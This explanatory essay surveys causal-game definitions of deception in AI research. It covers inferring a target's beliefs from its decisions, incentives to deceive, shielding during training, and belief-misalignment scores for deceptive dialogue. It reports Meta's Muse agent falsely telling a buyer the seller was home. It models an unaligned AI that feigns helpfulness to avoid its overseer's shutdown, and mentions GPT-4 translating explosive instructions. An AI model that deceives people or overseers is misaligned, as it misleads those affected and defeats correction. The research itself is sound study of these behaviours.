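# Inferring a Deceived Party's Beliefs from Its Decisions in Causal Models of Deception

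## Deception, belief and causal games

Deceiving someone is usually understood to mean intentionally causing them to believe something false. Some researchers who study AI systems have tried to turn this into a formal definition that a program could check. They use causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what in a situation, together with rules for how the influence works. These models represent actions and outcomes well, but beliefs are harder to include because nobody can observe them directly. Some of the formal definitions have no variable for what the deceived party believes, and researchers who use them infer the belief from what that party does.

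A case from September 2026 shows the role of belief in deception. A man named Usman drove to an apartment building in Toronto to buy a used keyboard that Matt Robb had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, had arranged the sale by writing in the first person from Robb's account. When Usman messaged from outside the building, the reply was "Yep I'm here!", according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. Robb was out and did not know that a buyer was downstairs. Usman waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's review of the messages. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. That response addresses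 what Muse was allowed to do for Robb, but not what Usman believed.

Muse told Usman something false. Whether it deceived him depends partly on what Muse intended, if software of this kind can intend anything, and partly on what Usman believed. If Usman had suspected from the message's tone that he was dealing with a bot and driven home, the message would have been just as false and any purpose behind it the same, but it would have been at most an attempt to deceive him. In fact he stood outside for 20 minutes, and the natural conclusion is that he believed Robb was upstairs. That is an inference from his behaviour, though, and he might have doubted the message but waited anyway because he had already made the drive.

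### The philosophical definition

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This definition excludes false beliefs caused by accident. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes to believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, because she did not intend to cause his false belief.

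Under Thomas Carson's definition, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The traditional definition is stricter, requiring the deceiver to believe that it is false. If a man with no opinion about whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and it turns out to be unsafe, he deceives her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) bases its formal definition on Carson's weaker condition. Carson also has a version under which intentionally sustaining a false belief that someone already holds counts as deception.

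All of these versions require some result in the target, the person the deceiver is trying to deceive. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure", so an attempt that doesn't produce the result is not deception. Lying does not require that result. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has lied but has not deceived Nicole.

The deceiver must also cause the false belief. In another constructed variation, Usman mistakes a neighbour at the window for Robb and never looks at his phone. He has the same false belief, but Muse's message played no part in it. Mahon's own definition further requires the deceiver to cause the belief by bringing about evidence. Under this definition, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove there are vampires in England and Ben reads it and is convinced, but not if he makes Ben believe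 in vampires by operating on his brain.

Much of the work on AI systems defines deception without requiring that it succeed. For Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, strategic deception is a systematic attempt by a system to give someone else a false belief in order to achieve some end. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares what an agent says or does with the information it has or with the actual state of its environment. Its example is an agent that reports a successful download after learning from its tool that the file does not exist. *AI deception* starts from the traditional definition and finds that applying it to language models poses a conceptual problem. A definition based on attempts or misreporting may well be enough to measure how prone a system is to deceive, and the tester can apply it without finding out what anybody believed. But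 to establish that a system deceived a particular person, we need to know what the person believed and whether the system caused that belief.

### Causal games

A causal game is a causal model that includes decision-makers. Hammond, Fox and colleagues set out the framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) by combining Judea Pearl's causal models with Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent games compactly as graphs.

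The nodes of the graph are variables. Chance variables stand for features of the environment, and the model gives their probabilities. Decision variables stand for the agents' choices, which have no probabilities until the agents choose how to act. Utility variables are numbers that measure how well each agent does. The arrows between nodes never form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility variable stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent sees the value at the arrow's tail before it chooses. An agent's choice can depend only on what it sees.

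An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary probabilistic model, and one can calculate each agent's expected utility, which is the utility it gets on average. A policy is a best response to the other agents' policies if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

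An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rules for all the other variables unchanged. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use a barometer to show what this adds to correlation. Low air pressure lowers the reading, but forcing the reading up does not change the air pressure. Interventions are more complicated in games because agents who know about one may change their policies in response. Hammond and colleagues therefore represent the agents' decision rules as separate variables, so a modeller can specify whether the rules stay fixed or adapt.

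The framework also has a deterministic form, the structural causal game, in which the randomly drawn background facts and the agents' policies determine the value of every variable. One can then ask what would have happened in the same episode if some variable had been different.

An actual cause is an event that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion, not a type of event that tends to bring it about. The simplest test is whether the outcome would not have happened without the event. This test fails when lightning and an arsonist's match both fall on a dry forest and either alone would have burned it. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore use a definition based on whether the outcome depends on the event under certain contingencies, such as the match not being dropped. Under this definition, an event can be an actual cause in one model of a situation but not in another, so it is important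 to have criteria for when a model is apt.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small game adapted from the economic literature on signalling. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use the same game to test ways of training an agent not to deceive.

The game has two agents, a signaller S and a target T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows its own type. S first defends or retreats. T sees this action but not S's type, then decides whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack and 1 for taking the action its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Each pair in the table gives S's payoff first and T's second.

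| S's type and action | T does not attack | T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the equilibrium that both papers study, S always defends, and T attacks if and only if S retreats. We can check that this is an equilibrium by holding each agent's policy fixed in turn and seeing whether the other agent could do better.

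If T attacks only when S retreats, both types of S defend. A strong S gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating. A weak S would otherwise prefer to retreat, but retreating draws an attack and leaves it with 1, whereas defending gets it 2.

Now fix S's policy. Since S defends whatever its type, seeing it defend gives T no new information:

P(strong | defend) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

T expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it holds back. S never retreats under this policy, so planning to attack if S retreats makes no difference to T's expected payoff. Neither agent gains by changing its policy alone.

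The equilibrium depends on T's threat to attack a retreating S, even though T never carries it out. If T would attack a retreating S less than half of the time, a weak S would do better to retreat. Bluffing gains S fairly little on average. Against this T, an S that always defends averages 2.9, while an honest S that defends when strong and retreats when weak would average 2.8. The bluff also lowers T's average payoff to 0.9, because against an honest S, T could attack only when S is weak and get 1 every time.

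Ward and colleagues call this one Nash equilibrium of the game, and there is another, in which S always retreats and T attacks if and only if S defends. A strong S then gets 2 by retreating and 1 by defending, while a weak S gets 3 by retreating and 0 by defending. T only ever sees retreats, so it again does best not to attack. This second equilibrium is implausible because it requires T to attack after an unexpected defence, which should suggest that S is strong. A weak S already gets 3, its highest possible payoff, and could only lose by defending, whereas a strong S could gain if T then held back. The same reasoning favours the first equilibrium, where only a weak S could gain from an unexpected retreat, so T's threat to attack makes sense.

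We can also intervene in the game to test whether S's decision caused T's. Suppose that S is weak, defends, and escapes attack. If we instead make S retreat but keep T's policy fixed, T attacks. T would not have held back without the defence, so the defence passes the simplest test for an actual cause of T's decision. This result depends on keeping T's policy fixed. If T knew that S was being forced to retreat regardless of its type, and could choose its policy again, it would learn nothing from the retreat. It would hold back, since the odds would still be nine to one that S was strong.

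### The missing node

The graph has five nodes: S's type, S's decision, T's decision, and a utility for each agent. One information link runs from S's type to S's decision, and another from S's decision to T's decision. The remaining arrows run into the utilities. S's utility depends on S's type and both decisions, while T's utility depends on S's type and T's decision.

The philosophical definition of deception requires S to cause T to have a false belief. When a weak S defends and T holds back, the obvious description is that S made T wrongly believe that S is strong. But the graph has a node for T's decision and none for T's belief. The 0.9 probability that a rational T should assign to S being strong can be calculated from the prior and S's policy, but it is not a variable in the graph, so no intervention can set it. As Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief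 in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, multi-agent influence diagrams assume that all agents share correct prior beliefs about the world and one another, and do not explicitly model anyone's subjective beliefs.

One way to fill the gap is to leave the graph as it is and say that T believes S is strong if T acts as though it had observed that S is strong, and would have acted differently had it observed that S was weak. The other is to add a variable for T's state of mind between what S does and what T decides.

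## Reading the belief off the decision

We inferred what Usman believed from what he did. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) turns this kind of inference into a definition of belief. Two other papers restate the definition. Sahbane and colleagues use it to check whether an agent in a game is deceptive, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule use it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) to decide which studies count as deception research.

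### The definition

The definition covers propositions about the variables in a causal game, such as "S is strong". T believes a proposition φ if T acts as it would had it observed that φ is true, and would act differently had it observed that φ is false. In symbols, let d be T's actual decision, d₁ the decision T would make on observing that φ is true, and d₀ the decision it would make on observing that φ is false. Then:

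T believes φ if and only if d = d₁ and d₁ ≠ d₀

We find d₁ and d₀ by adding an information link to the game so that T sees whether φ is true before it decides. This is a counterfactual observation, meaning that we ask what T would do if it had information it doesn't actually have. In the war game, T never learns S's type but still counts as having a belief about it, because T would attack if it could see that S was weak.

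In a game with known payoffs, we can work out d₁ and d₀ by assuming that T does whatever is best for it. With a real person, we would have to run an experiment or make an informed guess. Either way, T must be something that would respond to a change in its situation. Sahbane and colleagues therefore use a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

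Starace and colleagues list some properties of the definition, most of which are easy to derive. T cannot believe both φ and its negation, because believing φ requires d = d₁, believing the negation requires d = d₀, and the definition requires d₁ and d₀ to differ. T also cannot have a false belief about something it sees, because if T sees that φ is false, then d = d₀.

The definition also allows T to have no opinion. In a constructed variation on the war game, T can send a scout as well as attack or hold back. It would hold back if it saw that S was strong and attack if it saw that S was weak. If it sends the scout, it is acting on neither proposition, so it believes neither. This middle option disappears when T has only two actions, as in the original game. If T would respond differently to the two observations, its action must match one of those responses, so the definition assigns it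 a belief even if it is quite unsure. If T would do the same thing on either observation, Starace and colleagues describe its belief about φ as unidentifiable from its behaviour.

### The bluff as deception

With belief defined, S deceives T about φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Suppose S is weak and defends, and let φ be the proposition that S is strong. T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong. If it saw that S was weak, it would attack. T therefore believes φ, which is false.

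The condition on S's own belief also holds, but in a slightly odd way. S can see its own type, so one might expect a weak S to believe that it is weak. But S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour would be the same on either observation, and under the definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. That is enough for deception, because S only has to lack the false belief. If the definition had followed the traditional account and required S to believe that φ is false, an agent could have avoided counting as a deceiver by bluffing every time. (At this point Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe it is weak, where their own condition calls for "strong". This is a slip, although under their definition both statements are true.)

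### Testing S's intention

The remaining condition is that S intentionally causes T's decision. The test for this also depends on what an agent would do if things were different. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew he would, because he would still have started the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

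To apply the test to the war game, we fix T at not attacking and see whether S would still want to bluff. The table gives S's average payoff for each of three policies, first against T's actual policy and then against a T that never attacks.

| S's policy | T attacks if S retreats | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
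| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Against the real T, bluffing beats honesty by 0.1. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would be better by the same amount, because a weak S could safely retreat, as it prefers to. S therefore chose the bluff over the honest policy because of the bluff's effect on T.

The full definition compares the actual policy's payoff in the real game (2.9) with the alternative's payoff when the outcome is guaranteed (3.0). The guarantee must cover no more variables or settings than necessary, where a setting is one way the random draws can turn out. The war game has two settings, S strong and S weak. When S is strong, it defends under both the honest policy and the bluff, and T holds back without any guarantee. Guaranteeing that T holds back when S is weak is enough to raise the honest policy's average payoff to 3.0. Relative to the honest policy, S therefore intentionally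 causes T to hold back only when S is weak, which is also the only setting in which T is wrong about S's strength.

The result depends on which alternative we choose. If we compare the bluff with always retreating, fixing T at not attacking raises the alternative's utility only to 2.1, so S would still defend, and S's influence on T would not be a sufficient reason for its choice. The definition requires only that some alternative in a reference set passes the test, and the modeller chooses that set. An honest policy is a natural choice when the question is whether someone was dishonest.

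Ward and colleagues prove that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome is also an actual cause of it in the agent's own model. An agent therefore cannot intentionally bring about something it thinks it cannot influence. For deception, S's action must cause T's decision in S's model of the game. Their proof covers games with a single decision-maker, so to use it here we have to treat T's policy as part of S's environment.

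They also give a version of the test that doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. The tester fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. This version agrees with the original as long as the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. One of their examples uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Some agents trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent that trained with coins in many places did change course.

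The test can also go wrong when the intervention changes more than the outcome it is supposed to fix. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence named the explosive in plain English. Tests of belief can have the same problem. If someone had shown Usman that Robb was out, Usman would also have learned that the message was false, and he might have left because he no longer trusted the seller.

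### Incentives in the shutdown game

Before this definition of belief existed, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, used the idea of a counterfactual observation to define an incentive to deceive without defining belief. They argued that because the players' beliefs do not appear in the graph, we can reason about those beliefs only through their effects on what the players do.

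The main example is a game between an AI, S, and a human overseer, T. S is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and only S knows which. S chooses whether to help humans, and T sees this choice and decides whether to shut S down. S gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if T shuts it down. An aligned S also gets 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned S. T gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned S or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 otherwise.

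In the equilibrium they study, S always helps, and T shuts S down if and only if S doesn't help. An unaligned S gets 9 by helping and would get −9 by refusing, because T would shut it down. T learns nothing from seeing S help, since both types do it. The odds that S is aligned remain even, so T averages 0 whether or not it shuts S down. Sparing S is therefore a best response, but only because the two options tie.

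The definition of an incentive to deceive has three stages, starting with influence. S has an incentive to influence T's decision if T would have decided differently had S played some policy that was not a best response. If S were honest and helped only when aligned, T's best response would be to shut S down whenever it did not help, which would be half of the time. In equilibrium T never shuts S down, so S has an incentive to influence T.

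S has an incentive to signal its type to T if it has an incentive to influence T's decision that goes away once T can see the type. This holds in the shutdown game. If T could see S's type, it would shut down every unaligned S and spare every aligned one, whatever S did, so S influences T only through what its behaviour suggests about its type. If S could also affect T's decision in another way, such as by a bribe, its incentive to influence T would remain, and by this test S would have no incentive to signal.

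Finally, S has an incentive to deceive T about its type if S has an incentive to signal its type and T behaves differently in equilibrium than it would if it saw the type and S kept the same policy. T would shut S down half of the time if it saw the type, but in equilibrium it never does, so S has an incentive to deceive T.

Nobody can therefore have an incentive to signal to T a variable that T already observes. To test for such an incentive, we add a link that lets T see the variable. If T already has that link, adding it doesn't change the game. S would then have to both have and lack an incentive to influence T in the same equilibrium, which is impossible.

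Ward and colleagues also define truthful policies. S's policy is truthful about a variable if T's best response to it has T act as it would have if it had seen the variable. In a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal a variable, S has an incentive to deceive T about that variable if and only if S's policy is not truthful about it. They also prove that no policy of S gives T a higher expected payoff than a truthful one, provided that S's action affects T's payoff only through T's decision. In the shutdown game, T's average payoff would be 1 against a truthful S, compared with 0 in equilibrium.

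The 2022 definition counts many cases as deception. In another of their examples, an AI is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault, and the most accurate predictions are coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand. When the AI gives the coordinates, the operator has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, even though its reward doesn't depend on what the operator thinks or does. The 2023 definition excludes the case because it requires intention. Even if the operator were certain to make the same guess either way, the AI would still give the coordinates, because it would lose its reward by giving a simpler prediction. Influencing the guess was therefore not its reason for giving them.

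The two definitions also apply to different things. An incentive to deceive is a property of an equilibrium, so S has one in the shutdown game even when it happens to be aligned and T is right not to shut it down. The 2023 definition applies to individual occasions, so S can deceive T on one and not on another.

### Preventing deception in training

Because the 2023 definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every setting of a game, so it can't miss a case. In each setting, it tests whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether S and T believe φ, and whether φ is true. If all the conditions for deception hold in at least one setting, the program labels S's policy deceptive.

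They then compared two ways of using causal models to train an agent that does not deceive. One, path-specific objectives, trains S as though the path from its decision to T's decision did not exist. S then gains nothing from misleading T, but it also gains nothing from informing T. The other, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. When training produces a better policy, S adopts it only if the new policy passes the deception check.

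They tried both methods on the war game and on a guessing game. In the guessing game, S sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends T a report. T then bets on X. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if T bet on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. S's best policy is to report the next number in those cases and X otherwise. T should still trust the report, because it is right 90% of the time and a guess would be right only a third of the time.

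Suppose that X is 0 and S reports 1. T bets on 1, as it would if it had seen that X was 1. If it had seen that X was not 1, it would have bet on something else. So T falsely believes that X is 1. S does not believe that X is 1, because when S benefits from lying and X is 1, S reports 2.

Without any safeguard, S learned the deceptive policy. With either shielding or path-specific objectives, S did not deceive in either game. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game, but only shielding did so in the guessing game. Path-specific objectives left S with nothing to learn there, because S can affect its payoff in that game only by influencing T, and T knows nothing about X without S's report. The results favour shielding because it allows S to inform T as long as S doesn't deceive T.

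Both games are small enough that one can find the best policy with pen and paper. The war game has two settings and the guessing game has six. Each agent makes one decision, and the researchers kept T's policy fixed throughout. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every setting might not be feasible in a realistic problem, and that shielding needs a safe policy to start from and doesn't guarantee how good the final policy will be. The experiments show that the definition is precise enough to run as code and that training can use the result. They could not show that the definition correctly identifies beliefs, because T's payoffs and policy were part of the program and T had no beliefs beyond those the definition attributed to it.

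### The case for defining belief by behaviour

The most obvious advantage is that nobody has to look inside T's mind. T might be a person, a company or another AI system, and researchers disagree about whether some of these have beliefs at all. They can still agree on what T did and, with more effort, on what it would have done. For testing, *AI deception* doesn't require the deceiver to intend anything, but it still requires the signal to induce a false belief that changes the receiver's actions. A tester who uses that definition still needs some way to find out what the receiver believes. By contrast, the 2023 definition keeps intention and provides a behavioural test for both intention and belief.

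We can also run the test as an experiment by giving the information to T, or to someone in the same position, and comparing the resulting decision with T's original one. This is fairly easy with an AI system, because a tester can run the same system many times and change only what it sees. It is harder with people, because a person making the same decision again will remember the first time.

Philosophers have long defended the idea behind this, which they call dispositionalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it is true. The entry illustrates the view's appeal with an alien, Rudolfo, who arrives in a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Even if we knew nothing about what goes on inside his head, it would seem natural to say he believes that a field goal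 is worth three points.

The standard objection is that people with the same belief can behave differently because they want different things. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If we define the belief by listing the behaviour that goes with it, we also have to mention desires and other beliefs, so we are no longer explaining belief in terms of behaviour alone.

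The causal definition has a good answer to part of this objection, because it compares T's decision only with what T itself would have decided. Suppose a woman likes to walk in the rain. She would go out if she saw that it was raining and stay in if she saw that it was dry. If she goes out without looking, the definition correctly implies that she believes it is raining. We don't have to decide in advance what people who believe it is raining generally do, because we compare her action with her own responses to seeing the weather. Her desires affect those responses, but they are the same on both sides of the comparison. We may still need to know them to predict what she would have done.

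Another standard objection is that some beliefs barely show in behaviour. The entry mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, and an American who never travels but believes there is at least one church in Nice. The 2023 definition cannot attribute such beliefs when they make no difference to the decision in the model.

Frank Ramsey quantified the link between belief and action in "Truth and Probability" (1926), describing the degree of a belief, roughly, as the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. The 2023 definition does not use degrees of belief, so T either believes φ or does not. Ramsey also thought of the degree of a belief as a causal property that helps to produce behaviour in combination with what a person wants. The 2023 definition specifies a pattern of actual and possible decisions without mentioning any state that produces them.

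### Belief and acceptance

Starace and colleagues call the definition "belief as acceptance". They say an agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it is certain the proposition is true. In the war game, T acts as though it is certain that S is strong, even though a rational T would give this only a 90% chance.

Philosophers usually distinguish acceptance from belief. L. Jonathan Cohen argued that we choose what to accept but not what to believe. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, while on Cohen's view we either accept a proposition or we don't. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that acceptance depends on context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something for one purpose but not for another, and a person may accept things they don't believe.

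Suppose the treasurer of a charity thinks a promised donation will probably arrive. She leaves it out of the budget anyway, because running short would be much worse than having money left over. If she had known the donation was coming, she would have included it. That evening a friend offers her an even bet on the donation, and she bets that it will arrive. Applied to her budget, the definition implies that she believes the donation will not arrive, but applied to her bet, it implies that she believes it will.

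She can reasonably accept different things for different purposes, so there is no conflict if these are two cases of acceptance. But if they are beliefs, she contradicts herself within a day without having changed her mind. The proof that T cannot believe both φ and its negation doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one decision at a time. The definition therefore fits acceptance better than belief, and it departs from the traditional account of deception whenever people act on a false claim they do not believe.

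Some philosophers doubt that acceptance is a separate attitude. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that Bratman's version reduces to a combination of simpler elements and is useful only as shorthand. The treasurer, for example, thinks that the donation is likely and is very worried about running short, and together these could explain both the budget and the bet. On this account, her decisions are evidence about her credence and her priorities, but neither decision alone can distinguish the two.

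A defender of the definition can reply that acceptance is often what matters in practice. T loses in the war game because it holds back, and it would lose just as much if it held back despite serious doubts. Someone trying to stop an AI system from manipulating people into bad decisions may not need to know how convinced those people were.

### Sorting deception research

Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive algorithms, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Before scoring a project's risks, an evaluator uses the 2023 definition to decide whether the system deceives at all. They wanted a definition that would work across fields without access to internal mental states. Of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

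They also thought it important that a deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. In their own research, they built a game character that works out what a player wants and then steers the player towards something else. The players were language models with assigned personalities. In 95.8% of cases, the character misled them through true statements and selective framing. A fact-checker looking for false statements would have missed nearly all of these cases, but the behavioural definition covers them because it depends on what the target does.

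In the same research, a program that observed the players identified their motivations with 98–100% accuracy but their belief systems with only 49%. This suggests that motivations can be much easier to infer from behaviour than beliefs are, so inferring beliefs this way calls for caution. The belief systems were broad outlooks rather than beliefs about a single fact, so the result does not directly test the 2023 definition.

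Starace and colleagues classify this project as involving deception because they designed and optimised the character to deceive. They do not use the counterfactual test to establish this. Their approach is reasonable when the designers say what they are building, but it would not help with a system that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

The original definition requires only that the deceiver not believe φ. In their version for algorithms, Starace and colleagues also require that the algorithm would behave differently if φ were true. Taken literally, this excludes the bluff in the war game, because S would also have defended if it had been strong. It would also excuse a hypothetical car dealer who tells every customer that the car has never been in an accident and doesn't care whether it has. Under the original wording, the dealer deceives the customers whose cars have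 been in accidents, provided that they believe the claim and that the dealer meant to influence their decision, and this is surely the better result.

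## Giving the belief its own variable

Suppose a dealer falsely claims that a car has never been in an accident, and a customer believes him but doesn't buy the car because it costs too much. On the traditional account, he has deceived her by giving her a false belief, whether or not she buys the car. This is the main argument for an explicit belief variable, which goes between the message and the decision because people form a belief before they act on it.

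A belief variable can hold a credence instead of a yes or no, and it can influence more than one decision. The treasurer who left a donation out of her budget and then bet that it would arrive seemed to contradict herself when we inferred her beliefs from one decision at a time. If we give her a single credence of 70%, with arrows to both decisions, the contradiction disappears, because she thought the donation likely enough for an even bet but not for the budget.

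The formal definition in *AI deception* follows this order. It also requires the receiver's action to be rational given the belief and to benefit the signaller, at least potentially. Unusually, the belief has to conflict with what the signaller believes but does not have to be false. If a dealer wrongly thinks that a car has been in an accident and convinces a customer that it hasn't, he meets this condition even though the customer now believes the truth. On the traditional account, he tried to deceive her and failed. For longer interactions, the definition tracks the receiver's beliefs over time and treats the deception as sustained if those beliefs keep diverging from the truth to the signaller's advantage.

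### The listener model

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) base a measure of deception on a model of this kind. The speaker, S, wants something from the listener, T. In one of their tasks, S is selling a house and wants T to come and see it.

The state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false, such as whether the house has a garage. T starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible state. In each message, S can state a fact correctly, misstate it or leave it out. T then updates by Bayes's rule:

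new credence in a state ∝ (probability that S would send this message in that state) × (old credence in that state)

Finally, T chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its new credences. The first factor in the update is T's own model of S, which may be quite different from S's actual behavior. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener, who thinks anything S states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

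As a constructed example, take a buyer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the house has a garage, and let ε be 0.1. The seller says that it has one. The buyer's new credence is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If she will visit only when a garage is more likely than not, the message changes her decision. If she needs to be 90% sure, she stays at home, even though her credence rises by the same amount. When there is no garage, the message misleads her in both cases, and we can see this in the model without looking at what she does.

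The model can also represent someone who misleads with the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who correctly says a house has many bathrooms. The buyer infers that it also has many bedrooms, which she needs, and goes to see a house that doesn't have them. If the seller instead lies that a small house with many bedrooms is big, the buyer may end up with a more accurate belief about the bedrooms, which matter more to her than size. Both examples require the buyer to treat one fact as evidence about another. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections out of their experiments because human raters would have found the conversations hard to judge.

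### Measuring belief misalignment

Their measure, belief misalignment, compares T's distance from the truth before and after the conversation. For each fact, we take the difference between T's credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and ignore the sign. Adding these up gives T's total error. Then:

belief misalignment = (error after S's last message − error before S's first message) / number of messages from S

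A positive score means T ended up further from the truth. If T either believes or disbelieves each fact, the error is the number of facts T has wrong. The table follows one of their conversations, in which an honest seller describes a big house with a backyard but no garage or basement, in a quiet neighbourhood.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
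| Truth | yes | no | yes | no | yes | |
| Buyer at the start | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| After the first update | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| After the second | yes | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| After the third | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |

The buyer goes from two errors to none over three updates, so the score is −2/3, or about −0.67. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, counts every change in belief regardless of direction. The buyer changed her mind about two facts, then three, then one, for an average of 2. Regret scores in this task generally run from 0 to 2.5, so a score of 2 makes an honest seller look deceptive.

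Belief misalignment is measured from T's prior, so S adds nothing to the score by keeping T in an error that T already had. Keeping T in error can still be deception under the version of Carson's definition that covers sustaining a false belief. The war game shows a related problem. If T knows that S always defends, T is 90% sure that S is strong both before and after seeing S defend, so a weak S's bluff has a belief misalignment of zero. Now suppose that T is naive and thinks that S's action matches its type with probability 0.9. T's credence that S is strong then rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the score is about 0.09. S defends and T holds back in both cases, so the scores differ only because we made different assumptions about how T interprets S's action.

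### Estimating the listener's beliefs

In Abdulhai and colleagues' main experiments, the speaker and listener were both language models. To estimate T's beliefs, the researchers had a language model read the conversation and give its best guess about whether the listener believed each fact, instead of calculating the beliefs with Bayes's rule. They use the Bayesian listener to explain what the measure is for, but the scores depend on these guesses.

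To compare the measure with human judgment, they asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The conversations came from the house task and three others, in which a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over some items. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the ratings (0.788), followed by deceptive regret (0.738). Three measures that score the speaker's statements without accounting for the listener's beliefs had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672.

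This supports the idea that people think about the listener when they judge deception. The lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the top figure runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The raters were judging the speaker's deceptiveness, so their agreement does not show that a real listener would have formed the belief the model predicted.

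Some of the guesses look wrong. In one example, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya but never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the dedicated team that the donor imagines. The conversation scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to these omissions. But according to their own figures, the donor held both false beliefs before the conversation began, so those beliefs cannot have raised the score. It rose because the model guessed that the donor had stopped believing in the kitchen and had come to believe that the charity had high administrative costs. Nothing in the conversation seems to support either conclusion.

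In another example, a patient doesn't want to exercise. The nutritionist calls exercise one of the most effective ways to gain energy, but the language model's last guess is still that the patient doubts it works. The model may have confused what the patient wanted with what the patient believed. Inferring beliefs from decisions carries the same risk, and asking a language model for the belief does not remove it.

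### Before and after training

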